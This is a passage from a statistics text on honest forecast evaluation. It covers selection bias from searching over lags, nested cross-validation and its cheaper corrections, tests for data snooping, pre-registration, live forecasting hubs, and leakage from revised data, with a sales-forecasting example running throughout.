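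Selecting the same lag across test dates is also weaker evidence than it looks. The inner dates for test rows 21 and 22 share five of their six rows, so the two searches will often agree even if the lag won by chance. Only searches for the first two and last two test dates can be paired without any inner dates in common.

The temporalcv example uses 495 rows of simulated data and tunes a method that combines decision trees. All three outer searches chose the same settings, and the nested RMSE was 1.082. Ordinary cross-validation on shuffled rows gave 0.992, an 8.4% gap labeled "relative optimism" in the documentation. Some of that gap has causes other than selection, because the shuffled version trained on later values and on more rows than two of the three nested fits. The inner searches kept the rows in order, and their best RMSEs averaged 1.070, only 1% below the nested figure.

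Even that 1% mixes the selection bias with an opposing effect. Choosing the lowest error pulls the score down, but the inner models train on fewer rows, which raises their errors. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty*, a study of models that predict chemical properties from molecular structure, found that the two effects can cancel at a particular training size. That size depends on the data and the number of models, so an analyst cannot count on the effects cancelling.

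### Data with no signal

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested nested selection on at least 1,000 simulated datasets. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 in each of two classes, with 6,000 random features per sample. The features had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error of 50%.

The shrunken centroids classifier pulls the averages of two classes towards the overall average by an amount the researcher chooses, then assigns each sample to the class with the nearer average. Varma and Simon tried a range of amounts and kept the one with the lowest ten-fold cross-validation error. They also tuned two settings of a support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a boundary. They then applied each tuned classifier to 20,000 new samples to measure its true error. The table gives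 the average results.

| Data and classifier | Lowest cross-validation error | Nested estimate | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal, shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 54.2% | 50.0% |
| No signal, SVM | 41.7% | Not reported | 50.0% |
| 10 useful features of 6,000, SVM | Not reported | 35.3% | 32.0% |

In 18.5% of the datasets with no signal, the tuned shrunken-centroids classifier had an estimated error below 30%. A researcher with one of those datasets could easily have published a useless classifier as a good one.

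For the nested estimate, Varma and Simon left out one sample, tuned the classifier on the other 39, predicted the left-out sample and repeated this for all 40. The error estimates were a little too high, which they attribute to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That could explain part of the gap on the data with 10 useful features, but not the 54.2% on the data without a signal, where a classifier does no better with 40 samples than with 39. A more likely cause is that removing one sample leaves 19 from its class and 20 from the other, which makes the classifier slightly more likely to predict the wrong class.

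Varma and Simon also calculate the probability that the lowest estimated error among k equally good settings is below the true error. If the estimates are independent and each is as likely to be too low as too high, this probability is 1 − (1/2)ᵏ. For 12 lags it is 99.98%, but a normal approximation gives about 70% if the lags' MSEs have a correlation of 0.9.

### A cheaper correction

Nested selection takes a lot of computation with neural networks. With six inner and eight outer dates, the search over 3,888 combinations of settings and window lengths described earlier would need 186,624 training runs, before any refits. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues, 2017) proposes a correction that needs no extra training. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing repeatedly from the observed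 one with replacement.

In the sales example, the analyst forecasts each of the 8 test quarters with each of the 12 lags and stores the errors in a table with one row per quarter and one column per lag. She draws 8 rows at random, with repeats allowed, and finds the lag with the lowest error on those rows. She then records that lag's error on the rows she did not draw, about 2.7 of the 8 on average. She repeats this several hundred times and reports the average of the recorded errors. Each repetition imitates choosing a lag using some quarters and then forecasting others with it.

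Under ordinary cross-validation with K folds and C candidates, nested selection trains K²C + K + 1 models, counting the final one. With 10 folds and 12 candidates, nested selection trains 1,211 models and the bootstrap correction trains 121. Tsamardinos and colleagues compared the methods in simulated classification problems with 20 to 1,000 cases and 50 to 2,000 candidates. The selected candidate's uncorrected accuracy was up to 17 percentage points too high. The nested estimate was almost unbiased. The bootstrap estimate was more pessimistic, by 1.3 points on average and by 3.4 points at worst, with 20 cases.

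They repeated the comparison on samples from nine real datasets with 610 candidates. Both corrections had low bias overall, though the nested estimate was slightly too optimistic on two of the datasets with 40 cases.

An older correction, by Tibshirani and Tibshirani, also needs no extra training. For each fold, it subtracts the lowest error of any candidate from the overall winner's error, then adds the average difference to the winner's average error. Tsamardinos and colleagues found it unreliable in small samples. It would work poorly on the sales data, because each fold would be a single quarter. If each quarter had some lag that predicted it almost exactly, the correction would nearly double the winner's error.

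The bootstrap correction treats rows as independent, and Tsamardinos and colleagues tested it on classification data with no time order. One-step forecast errors from a regression with the right lags are close to independent, so the correction may work tolerably there. Year-ahead errors overlap, so a row left out of the bootstrap sample will often resemble a neighboring row in it, which would make the estimate too optimistic. Drawing rows at random also ignores drift, since a lag chosen partly on data from quarter 28 may be tested on quarter 21.

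*Confidence Interval Estimation of Predictive Performance in the Context of AutoML* (2024) describes a version of the bootstrap that draws whole cross-validation folds instead of rows. It is designed for speed, but it would also keep neighboring errors together if each fold were a run of consecutive quarters. With 8 test quarters, the analyst would have only four runs of two, so she is better off with nested selection, whose 584 fits a computer can finish almost at once. The bootstrap makes more sense for a network that is slow to train on a long series.

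### Why a plain test of the winner misleads

An analyst may also want to know whether her best lag beats a benchmark, such as persistence, by more than luck would explain. The usual tool is the Diebold–Mariano test. For each test date, she subtracts the model's squared error from the benchmark's:

$$d_t = e_{0,t}^2 - e_{1,t}^2$$

The null hypothesis is that d averages zero over the long run. The test statistic is the sample average of d divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level in a one-sided test. For forecasts h steps ahead, neighboring values of d are correlated, so the standard error must include their autocovariances up to lag h − 1.

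The test is valid for two sets of forecasts that the analyst chose beforehand. If she tests the best of 12 lags on the same dates she used to choose it, her statistic is the highest of 12. If no lag is useful, it would exceed 1.645 about 46% of the time if the 12 statistics were independent, and about 27% of the time if each pair had a correlation of 0.5.

The nested forecasts avoid this problem because she chose each lag without using the error it is tested on. She can therefore compare the eight nested errors with those of persistence in an ordinary Diebold–Mariano test. This is close to the use that Diebold (2015) defends in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*. He says the test was intended for comparing forecasts and that many researchers have misused it to compare models, for which simpler and more convincing full-sample methods exist.

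Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, show that in small samples the estimated long-run variance is often negative at longer horizons, which leaves the test without a valid standard error. For year-ahead sales forecasts, the analyst would have to estimate three autocovariances from 8 values, and strongly negative estimates could outweigh the variance.

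### The Reality Check and superior predictive ability

Some analysts have already searched on the test dates, or want to know whether anything in a large collection of models works. White (2000), in *A Reality Check for Data Snooping*, offers a test for this case. For each candidate k, let d̄ₖ be the average advantage over the benchmark across n test dates. The null hypothesis is that even the best candidate has no true advantage:

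$$H_0:\ \max_k E[d_k] \le 0, \qquad V = \max_k \sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k$$

To find out how large V would be by luck, White resamples the dates:

1. Draw n test dates with replacement, in runs of consecutive dates, so that the resampled data keep some of the original dependence. Use the same dates for every candidate.
2. For each candidate, compute the average advantage on the drawn dates and subtract its original average, d̄ₖ.
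3. Multiply the largest of these differences by √n and record it.
4. Repeat 500 or 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of recorded values that are above V.

The subtraction in step 2 gives every candidate a true advantage of zero in the resampled data, so any apparent winner there wins by chance. Using the same dates for all the candidates preserves the correlation between them, so a search over 12 nearly identical lags receives a smaller correction than a search over 12 unrelated predictors. The analyst does not have to refit any model.

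White applied the Reality Check to daily returns on the S&P 500. He built all 3,654 regressions that combine a constant with three of 29 indicators used by traders, and compared them with a benchmark containing only the constant. Over 758 trading days from June 1991 to May 1994, the best regression had an RMSE of 0.006373, against 0.006410 for the benchmark. Testing that regression as if it were the only one gave a p-value of 0.107, which some researchers would call borderline, while the Reality Check, which accounts for the search over all the regressions, gave 0.367.

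The correction covers only the candidates the analyst includes. If she tried three ways of seasonally adjusting sales before choosing one, all 36 combinations belong in the test. White shows that she can update V and the resampled maxima as she adds each model, without storing the earlier forecasts. Researchers working separately could share these values to correct for their combined search.

The Reality Check loses power when the list includes poor models. Suppose √n d̄ has a standard deviation of 1 for one lag and 5 for a very bad lag. The bad lag has no chance of winning, but step 2 resets its true advantage to zero, and its wide scatter then determines most of the resampled maxima. The 5% threshold rises from about 1.6 to 8.2, and a lag with a real advantage will probably fall below it.

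In *A test for superior predictive ability*, published in 2005, the economist Peter Hansen makes two changes. He divides each candidate's average advantage by its standard error, which puts noisy and steady candidates on the same scale:

$$T = \max\left(\max_k \frac{\sqrt{n}\,\bar d_k}{\hat\omega_k},\ 0\right)$$

Here ω̂ₖ is the estimated standard deviation of √n d̄ₖ. He also does not reset a candidate to zero if its standardized advantage is below −√(2 ln ln n), which means it did clearly worse than the benchmark. This limit is about −1.9 for White's 758 days and −1.2 for eight quarters. In the example with two lags, these changes would bring the threshold back to about 1.6.

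Both tests rely on large-sample theory, but the sales data have only eight test quarters. Drawn in runs of about two, these quarters provide roughly four separate pieces of evidence, so neither p-value would be reliable.

### When the larger model contains the benchmark

All of White's regressions contained the benchmark, since setting the three indicators' coefficients to zero leaves only the constant. Econometricians call such models nested, a different use of the word from nested selection. Estimating extra coefficients whose true value is zero adds noise to the forecasts, so the larger model should have the higher error. For a regression fitted to 20 independent rows, the formula in the previous section gives an average squared error of 1.05σ² with no lag and 1.11σ² with one useless lag. This difference of about 6% biases a Diebold–Mariano test against the lag.

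Clark and West (2005), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, a working paper whose final version appeared in 2007, remove the handicap. Let ŷ₁ be the smaller model's forecast, ŷ₂ the larger model's, and e₁ and e₂ their errors. Then

$$e_1^2 - e_2^2 = -2e_1(\hat y_1 - \hat y_2) - (\hat y_1 - \hat y_2)^2$$

If the extra lag is useless, the first term on the right averages about zero, because nothing in the forecasts predicts e₁. The other term can never be positive, and it is the source of the handicap. Clark and West add it back:

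$$f_t = e_{1,t}^2 - \left[e_{2,t}^2 - (\hat y_{1,t} - \hat y_{2,t})^2\right]$$

The test statistic is the average of f divided by its standard error, and a value above 1.645 favors the larger model at the 5% level. For example, suppose sales are 60, the smaller model forecasts 56, and the larger model forecasts 57. The squared errors are 16 and 9, and the adjustment is the squared difference between the forecasts, which is 1, so f is 16 − 9 + 1 = 8 instead of the unadjusted 7.

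Clark and West ran 48 sets of simulations of one-step forecasts in which the extra predictors were useless. At the 10% level, the median false-alarm rate was below 1% for the unadjusted test and about 8% for the adjusted test. The unadjusted test flags predictors so rarely that it would also miss many that work.

A significant result means that the extra lag has some predictive value, but the larger model may still forecast worse. With 20 training rows, including a lag may reduce σ² by 3%, while estimating its coefficient increases expected squared forecast error by about 6%. The unadjusted comparison is the relevant one for a forecaster deciding which model to use next quarter, because it includes estimation error.

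The Clark–West adjustment does not account for a search over lags either. If no lag matters, the highest of 12 Clark–West statistics will exceed 1.645 far more than 5% of the time. The analyst would have to compare it with the distribution of the highest of 12 statistics under that assumption, as in the Reality Check.

### Averaging, shrinkage and simpler models

An analyst can reduce her dependence on one lucky lag by averaging the forecasts from all 12. For any outcome y and forecasts f₁ to f_m with average f̄,

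$$(y - \bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_k (y - f_k)^2 - \frac{1}{m}\sum_k (f_k - \bar f)^2$$

The average forecast's squared error is therefore never higher than the candidates' average squared error, and it is lower whenever their forecasts differ. In the earlier case, lag 1 has a true MSE of 1 and the other 11 lags each have 1.1. Suppose the forecast errors have a correlation of 0.95.

| Method | True MSE |
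|---|---|
| Lag 1, if the analyst knew it was best | 1.00 |
| Average of all 12 forecasts | 1.04 |
| Lag with the lowest error on 8 quarters | 1.08 |
| Lag with the lowest error on 100 quarters | 1.03 |

Averaging beats searching with 8 quarters, but searching is slightly better with 100. Because averaging involves no choice, the analyst can also use all 8 test quarters to measure its accuracy without bias. Equal weights work badly if one lag is far better than the rest, as lag 4 might be for a strongly seasonal business. Estimating the weights from 8 quarters would be another form of search.

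With shrinkage methods such as the lasso and ridge regression, the forecaster chooses one penalty, λ, instead of one of 4,095 subsets. A small change in λ usually changes the forecasts only a little, so the candidates' errors are highly correlated and the lowest is a less optimistic estimate of forecast error. *Reliable estimation of prediction errors for QSAR models under model uncertainty* similarly notes that selection bias can be negligible when researchers compare only a few stable models.

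The analyst still has to choose λ in the inner loop. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025), a paper on forecasting market volatility, uses nested cross-validation to choose both λ and the length of the training window, and to estimate the error.

The one-standard-error rule favors simple models. The analyst finds the candidate with the lowest inner error, computes the standard error of that error, and chooses the simplest candidate whose error is no more than one standard error higher. A difference this small could easily be luck, and a model with fewer lags has fewer coefficients to estimate.

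Suppose the inner MSEs are 21 for lag 1 alone, 17 for lags 1–2, 16 for lags 1–3 and 18 for lags 1–4. With six inner dates and normal errors, the standard error of an MSE is about 58% of its value, or about 9 for the lowest MSE of 16. The rule therefore accepts any model with an MSE up to 25 and chooses lag 1. On a series this short, the rule will choose the smallest model almost regardless of the data, so the analyst could just as well fix lag 1 in advance.

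She could instead use the standard error of the difference between two candidates, which excludes the errors they share. If their MSEs have a correlation of 0.9, this standard error is about 26% of the lowest MSE, or 4, and the rule chooses lags 1–2. Either version belongs inside the inner loop, with the outer dates used to measure the result.

### Eight test dates are still few

Nesting removes the bias from selection but does not make the estimate more precise. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites experiments on small classification datasets in which nested cross-validation removed the inflation but increased the variance. In the sales example, eight nested errors give a confidence interval as wide as eight errors from a lag fixed in advance.

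The same imprecision limits the tests. If the nested forecasts truly had a 20% lower squared error than persistence, that would be a valuable improvement, but with eight quarters a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test at the 5% level would detect it at best about one time in six. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 106 quarters. A non-significant result on eight quarters is therefore weak evidence that the lags are useless.

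Starting the outer test at row 17 would give 12 test dates, but the first inner fit would have only 10 rows. A company with many products could do better by choosing lags on, say, 40 of them and testing those lags on 10 others. *Series-wise Cross-validation for Global Time Series Forecasting* (2026) describes this kind of design, with an outer loop that holds out whole series and an inner loop that chooses settings on the later part of the remaining series. The gain would be smaller than with the same number of independent products, because a recession affects most products at once.

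Nested selection also cannot correct faults in the data or the outer split. If the analyst uses revised GDP figures that were not available at the forecast date, the outer errors will tend to be too low, however carefully she nests the search.

Nested selection also gives an optimistic result if the analyst changes the procedure after seeing the outer result. Suppose the nested RMSE disappoints her, so she adds advertising, then tries eight inner dates, then switches to the lasso, and reports the best version. Even if each version nested its search correctly, she has used the outer test dates to choose between them. If five versions are equally good, with a true MSE of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between their measured MSEs, the lowest measured MSE will average about 0.82.

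## Pre-registration and forecasts made before the outcome

Splitting data into training and test periods leaves no record of how often the analyst looked at the test error or what she changed afterwards. Pre-registration creates that record. Before seeing any results, she writes down the candidates, the selection rule and the measure of success, and deposits the plan with a service that dates it. Readers can then compare the plan with the finished study.

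An analyst who fixes lag 1 in advance and tests it once gets the same RMSE whether or not she registers her plan. But without registration, a reader cannot tell whether she tested only lag 1 or tried twelve candidates and reported the best.

### Choices that a data split cannot detect

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) point out in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* that researchers can make a result look better without misusing the test data. Their example is a forecast of how often users will re-post a social media message. A model that predicts whether a message will get at least 10 re-posts can be right almost 100% of the time, because few messages do. A model that predicts the number of re-posts has an R² of about 35%. Someone who tries both on validation data and publishes only the first has not misused the test data, but readers will think re-posting is far more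 predictable than it is. The sales analyst could likewise forecast only whether sales will rise, or leave out a baseline that beats her model.

Hofman and colleagues adapt pre-registration, already common in psychology, medicine and economics, by splitting it into two forms. The researcher completes the first before training any model, stating the question, target, predictors, data, error measure and baselines. She completes the second after choosing a model but before testing it, recording the method, its settings and random seeds, any earlier use of the test data, and any changes to the first form.

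Six PhD students who did machine-learning research tried the forms in individual 90-minute sessions. Their task was to predict depression in teenagers from a 2016 survey of American 12th graders, with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 predictors. Before the session, each student received training data with the values in each column shuffled, so they could check for missing and odd values but could not see how the predictors were related to the outcomes.

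Several students had to be reminded to commit to an exact plan. One wanted to register both a classification and a regression, and another could not decide whether to fill missing values with the mean or the mode. When asked what they would do if the test accuracy was lower than expected, three students said they would keep to the plan. The other three described going back to the test data, for example after changing the model's size or settings, and two of those three thought they could keep updating the registration. Five of the six students saw benefits in the forms.

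The trial had no comparison group and recorded what students said they would do, so it cannot show that registration makes published accuracy figures more trustworthy. It suggests that filling in a form is not enough to teach the rule behind it, since minutes after registering a plan, half of these students said they would reuse the test data.

### A registration for the sales forecast

The sales analyst can fix her selection rule completely in advance, so she needs only one form.

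| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data and vintage | Quarterly sales, quarters 1 to 40. Each forecast uses the accounts as they stood ten days after the previous quarter closed. |
| Target and horizon | Total sales, one quarter ahead |
| Candidate lags | Twelve regressions, each with an intercept and one lag of sales, from lag 1 to lag 12 |
| Selection rule | Lowest AICc on the 20 training rows (quarters 13 to 32). The lag then stays fixed, and the analyst re-estimates its coefficient each quarter. |
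| Error measure | RMSE |
| Baseline | Persistence |
| Test dates | Quarters 33 to 40, scored once |
| Number of runs | One, because least squares gives the same answer every time |
| Success | An RMSE at least 32% below the baseline's. A smaller gain counts as "not determined". |
| Departures | A dated list with reasons. The result of the original plan appears beside any changed version. |
| Earlier access to the test data | The analyst has seen all 40 quarters in company reports. |

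The required gain is as large as 32% because there are only eight test quarters. Suppose the regression is no better than persistence, and the two methods' errors are normal with a correlation of 0.8. The regression's RMSE would still be at least 10% lower about a third of the time by luck. Requiring a 32% gain cuts the chance of passing by luck to 5%. Fixing the test dates also prevents the search over split dates that Hansen and Timmermann studied. For a neural network, she would list the random seeds in the entry on runs and state that she will average the forecasts.

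### When the analyst already knows the series

The last entry in the table is the plan's main weakness. A date stamp proves that the plan existed on a certain day, but not that she had not already tried all 12 lags. Even if she had run no forecasts, she may remember that sales grew steadily over the last two years and so know that persistence will be too low nearly every quarter, making it an easy baseline to beat.

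*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (Nicolaysen, 2026) compares three pretrained models with two older methods on past data. All five forecast the carbon intensity of electricity (emissions per kilowatt-hour) in nine Nordic zones, up to 96 hours ahead. Nicolaysen carefully registered the design, analysis code and decision rule with a service that ties a file's digital fingerprint to the Bitcoin blockchain. This proves when the plan was registered, but because the data already existed, readers still have to trust that no forecasts were made before then.

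The pretrained models' training data could also have included data from the main test year, 2025. Nicolaysen therefore added a second test that began on October 16, 2026, the day after the newest model's release. It had only 14 daily starting dates, compared with 361 in 2025.

| Average percentage error | 361 dates in 2025 | 14 dates after release |
|---|---|---|
| Three pretrained models | 6.2% to 6.4% | 8.0% to 8.5% |
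| Two older methods | 7.3% to 7.6% | 9.2% to 9.3% |

The pretrained models' errors rose by 29% to 35% and the older methods' errors by 23% to 26%, so most of the increase probably came from a period that was harder to forecast, not from leakage. The pretrained models' advantage shrank in five of the six comparisons, but never by enough to cross the registered threshold for possible contamination.

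### Forecasting what has not happened yet

Many competitions handle the problem of prior knowledge by keeping the test outcomes secret. A stronger method is to collect the forecasts before the outcomes exist. *TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform that does this for electricity prices, demand and generation, in repeated rounds:

1. The platform opens a round and supplies the latest history of each series.
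2. Participants upload forecasts for a fixed horizon.
3. The platform closes the round before the next value arrives and rejects late entries.
4. Once the outcomes are in, it scores every forecast.

Participants have 14 minutes to submit forecasts for data that arrive every 15 minutes. The platform started with 186 series. It archives each version of the data, so researchers can check which data a model could have used.

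Its first published rankings are weaker evidence than the protocol suggests, because they come from a simulated run over 2025. Each pretrained model entered the simulation only from its release date, but the outcomes already existed when the platform ran the model. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a new model is never scored on outcomes observable before it joined. *Impermanent* (2026) applies live scoring to software development activity on GitHub.

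Research teams submit forecasts to epidemic forecast hubs on a common schedule and in a common format. FluSight, run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), collects weekly forecasts of influenza hospital admissions for the country and each state, and scores them once the actual figures are available. Each forecast is a set of prediction intervals. The usual score is the weighted interval score (WIS), which penalizes intervals that are wide or miss the outcome, so lower scores are better.

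Submitting forecasts live prevents leakage from the outcomes, but a team that enters 12 models and later cites only the best still overstates its accuracy. Rankings also depend on the measure. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that its model, Influpaint, came first of 36 in FluSight's 2024–25 season on WIS and on average absolute error. On relative WIS, which compares each model with a constant baseline, the same forecasts came 11th. A team that registers its main measure before the season cannot switch to a more flattering one afterwards.

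### An 11% gain from revised data

A retrospective test can give a model better data than live forecasters had. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün et al., 2025, later published in *Nature*) introduced Google's Empirical Research Assistance (ERA) system, which uses a large language model to write and improve scientific programs. One test was to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories during the 2024–25 season. ERA's average WIS was 25.9, an 11% improvement on the 29.1 of the CDC hub's ensemble, which combines the teams' forecasts.

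The hub's teams made their forecasts from the figures available each week, while ERA's forecasts used the final figures. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, grouped the forecasts by how much the most recent figure was later revised.

| Later revision of the latest figure | Share of forecasts | ERA's WIS divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
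| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the figures were hardly revised, and the nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, produced 20% of its total gain. Bracher and Funk conclude that leakage explains virtually all of the gain. Their evidence is strong but indirect, because they did not rerun ERA on the original figures. ERA also kept an 8% advantage where revisions were between 1% and 5%, although its advantage was only 2% across the 61% of cases where revisions added or removed 10 or fewer admissions.

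A live test followed in the 2025–26 season. *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ensemble of machine-written models consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The method may therefore be very good. But the live result does not confirm the 11%, because the team had revised the system to combine several models instead of selecting one, and a model's relative performance can change a lot between seasons.

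### Data vintages

A data vintage is a copy of a series as it stood on a particular date. Case counts usually rise as late reports come in, while percentages can rise or fall, according to *Real-time forecasting of data revisions in epidemic surveillance streams*. Cutting off the final series at each forecast date does not reproduce a vintage, because the values before the cut include later corrections.

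*Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* deliberately used final figures in this way to see how models would perform in ideal conditions. That is a reasonable question if the report states it, but the resulting error is not what to expect in live use.

Revisions can also change which lag is best. Suppose a series has an autocorrelation of φ that decays geometrically, and the first published value equals the final one plus an independent error. Let v be the variance of that error as a share of the series' variance. If the value two periods back is already final, the R² of each lag on its own is

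$$R^2_{\text{lag 1}} = \frac{\varphi^2}{1+v}, \qquad R^2_{\text{lag 2}} = \varphi^4$$

Lag 2 therefore forecasts better than lag 1 when v is greater than 1/φ² − 1. With φ = 0.95, the threshold is 11%, which corresponds to revisions with a standard deviation about a third of the series' own. In a test on final figures, v is zero and lag 1 looks better, so the analyst would choose the wrong lag for live use no matter how many rows she had.

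Delays matter as well as revisions. *Recommendations for the analysis of leading indicators in epidemic surveillance* gives the example of an indicator that moves two weeks before the target but takes one week to reach forecasters, leaving one week of useful warning.

Archives that store two dates for every value solve both problems. *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* describes one such archive, the COVIDcast database, which records when the events happened and when the database issued the figure. A researcher can request only the values issued by a given day, as Shen and colleagues did for their hospital nowcasts. But the database returns the latest issue by default, so anyone who doesn't specify a date will get revised figures.

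Researchers can sometimes rebuild the vintages without an archive. *Covid-19 outbreak and beyond*, a study of Swiss quarterly GDP, used the number of workers on reduced hours as a predictor. The researchers used records of the payments settled one to seven months later to reconstruct what forecasters would have seen. The sales analyst's task is easier if she saves a dated copy of the accounts each quarter.

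### Objections to registration

Collecting eight new quarterly outcomes takes two years, and even then they could reveal only a large gain over persistence. More frequent data shorten the wait. By Nicolaysen's formula, about 44 daily forecasts would be enough to detect a difference of 1.3 percentage points, close to the largest gap in that study. Collecting 44 quarterly outcomes would take 11 years.

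A few quarters of live forecasts can show that an error estimate was far too optimistic. If the true RMSE is twice the reported one and the errors are normal and independent, a 5% test would detect the problem about 67% of the time after four quarters and 87% after eight. The analyst can publish her historical test now, state that she had already seen the series, and begin recording live forecasts. Nicolaysen does both, keeping a daily log of new forecasts and marking missed days as lost instead of filling them in later.

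Another worry is that pre-registration is too rigid. One student in Hofman and colleagues' trial feared that it would limit creativity, and another found it hard to name the best measure in advance. A third decided during training that the mode would fill gaps better than the registered mean, but kept the mean. The form would have allowed the change if the student had reported it before the test. Nicolaysen's log lists 12 departures, eight from before registration and four from after. An analyst can also register a rule for choosing lags without committing to any particular lag.

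A rule fixed in advance can still be a poor one. Nicolaysen registered that any gap below 2.989 points on the 14 later dates would count as "not determined". All six gaps fell below that threshold, although four had p-values under 0.05. The threshold was based on how much the gap between the two older methods varied in 2025, and most of the gaps in the later test varied much less. The rule was probably too strict, but the study reports the p-values beside the verdicts, so readers can judge for themselves.

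The most serious objection to pre-registration is that people can ignore it. A researcher may depart from the plan without saying so, and reviewers may never open it. Registration services also let researchers keep plans private until they release them, so an analyst could register 12 plans and reveal only the one that worked. Hofman and colleagues accept that registration depends on honest authors and attentive readers, and that the people who register may already be the careful ones. Live platforms rely less on goodwill because they reject late forecasts automatically. Some journals offer registered reports, in which reviewers assess the plan before the study begins, so a disappointing result is less likely to go unpublished.

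### Reporting a search that has already happened

Many analysts will read this advice after choosing their lags on the test data, but they can still report what they did. REFORMS (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023), a checklist for research that uses a machine-learning model's performance as scientific evidence, covers most of the necessary information. A group of 19 researchers from several disciplines agreed on its 32 items, which are divided into eight modules. The need for such reporting is large, since Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* lists 648 papers affected by leakage in 30 fields as of May 2024.

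Several items apply to lag selection. Authors should describe every model they trained, explain how they split the data, tuned the settings, and chose which models to report, and say why the baselines are fair. They should also explain why each predictor is legitimate and how they kept test data out of preparation and modeling. Answers to the items on evaluation and selection would have shown whether Su and colleagues' influenza results came from validation or test weeks.

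Kapoor and colleagues cite the NeurIPS machine-learning conference as an encouraging precedent. About half of the papers submitted in 2018 came with code and data, and more than 75% did after the conference introduced a checklist in 2019. Other changes may have contributed, and it is easier to verify that researchers shared their code than how many models they tried. In *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, a post in the AI Snake Oil newsletter, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a checklist is far from enough.

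At the least, an analyst who chose lags on test data should list every lag she tried, show all the scores and call the result exploratory. Suppose these were the RMSEs on her eight test quarters, in thousands of dollars:

| Lag | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test RMSE | 4.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 4.9 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

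If she reported only lag 4, readers would see a model that beat persistence by 12.5%. The full table shows that nine of the 12 lags did worse than persistence. She should write that lag 4 was the best of 12 on these quarters, that its RMSE is probably lower than it would be on new quarters, and that she will test it from quarter 41 onwards.

She should also publish the 96 individual errors, one for each lag in each quarter. Readers could then see whether one unusual quarter determined which lag won, and with a longer test period they could run White's Reality Check themselves. She should also list the other things she varied, such as the error measure, the length of the test period and any models she abandoned. If she no longer knows how many versions she tried, she should say so, because readers will otherwise assume there were only 12.
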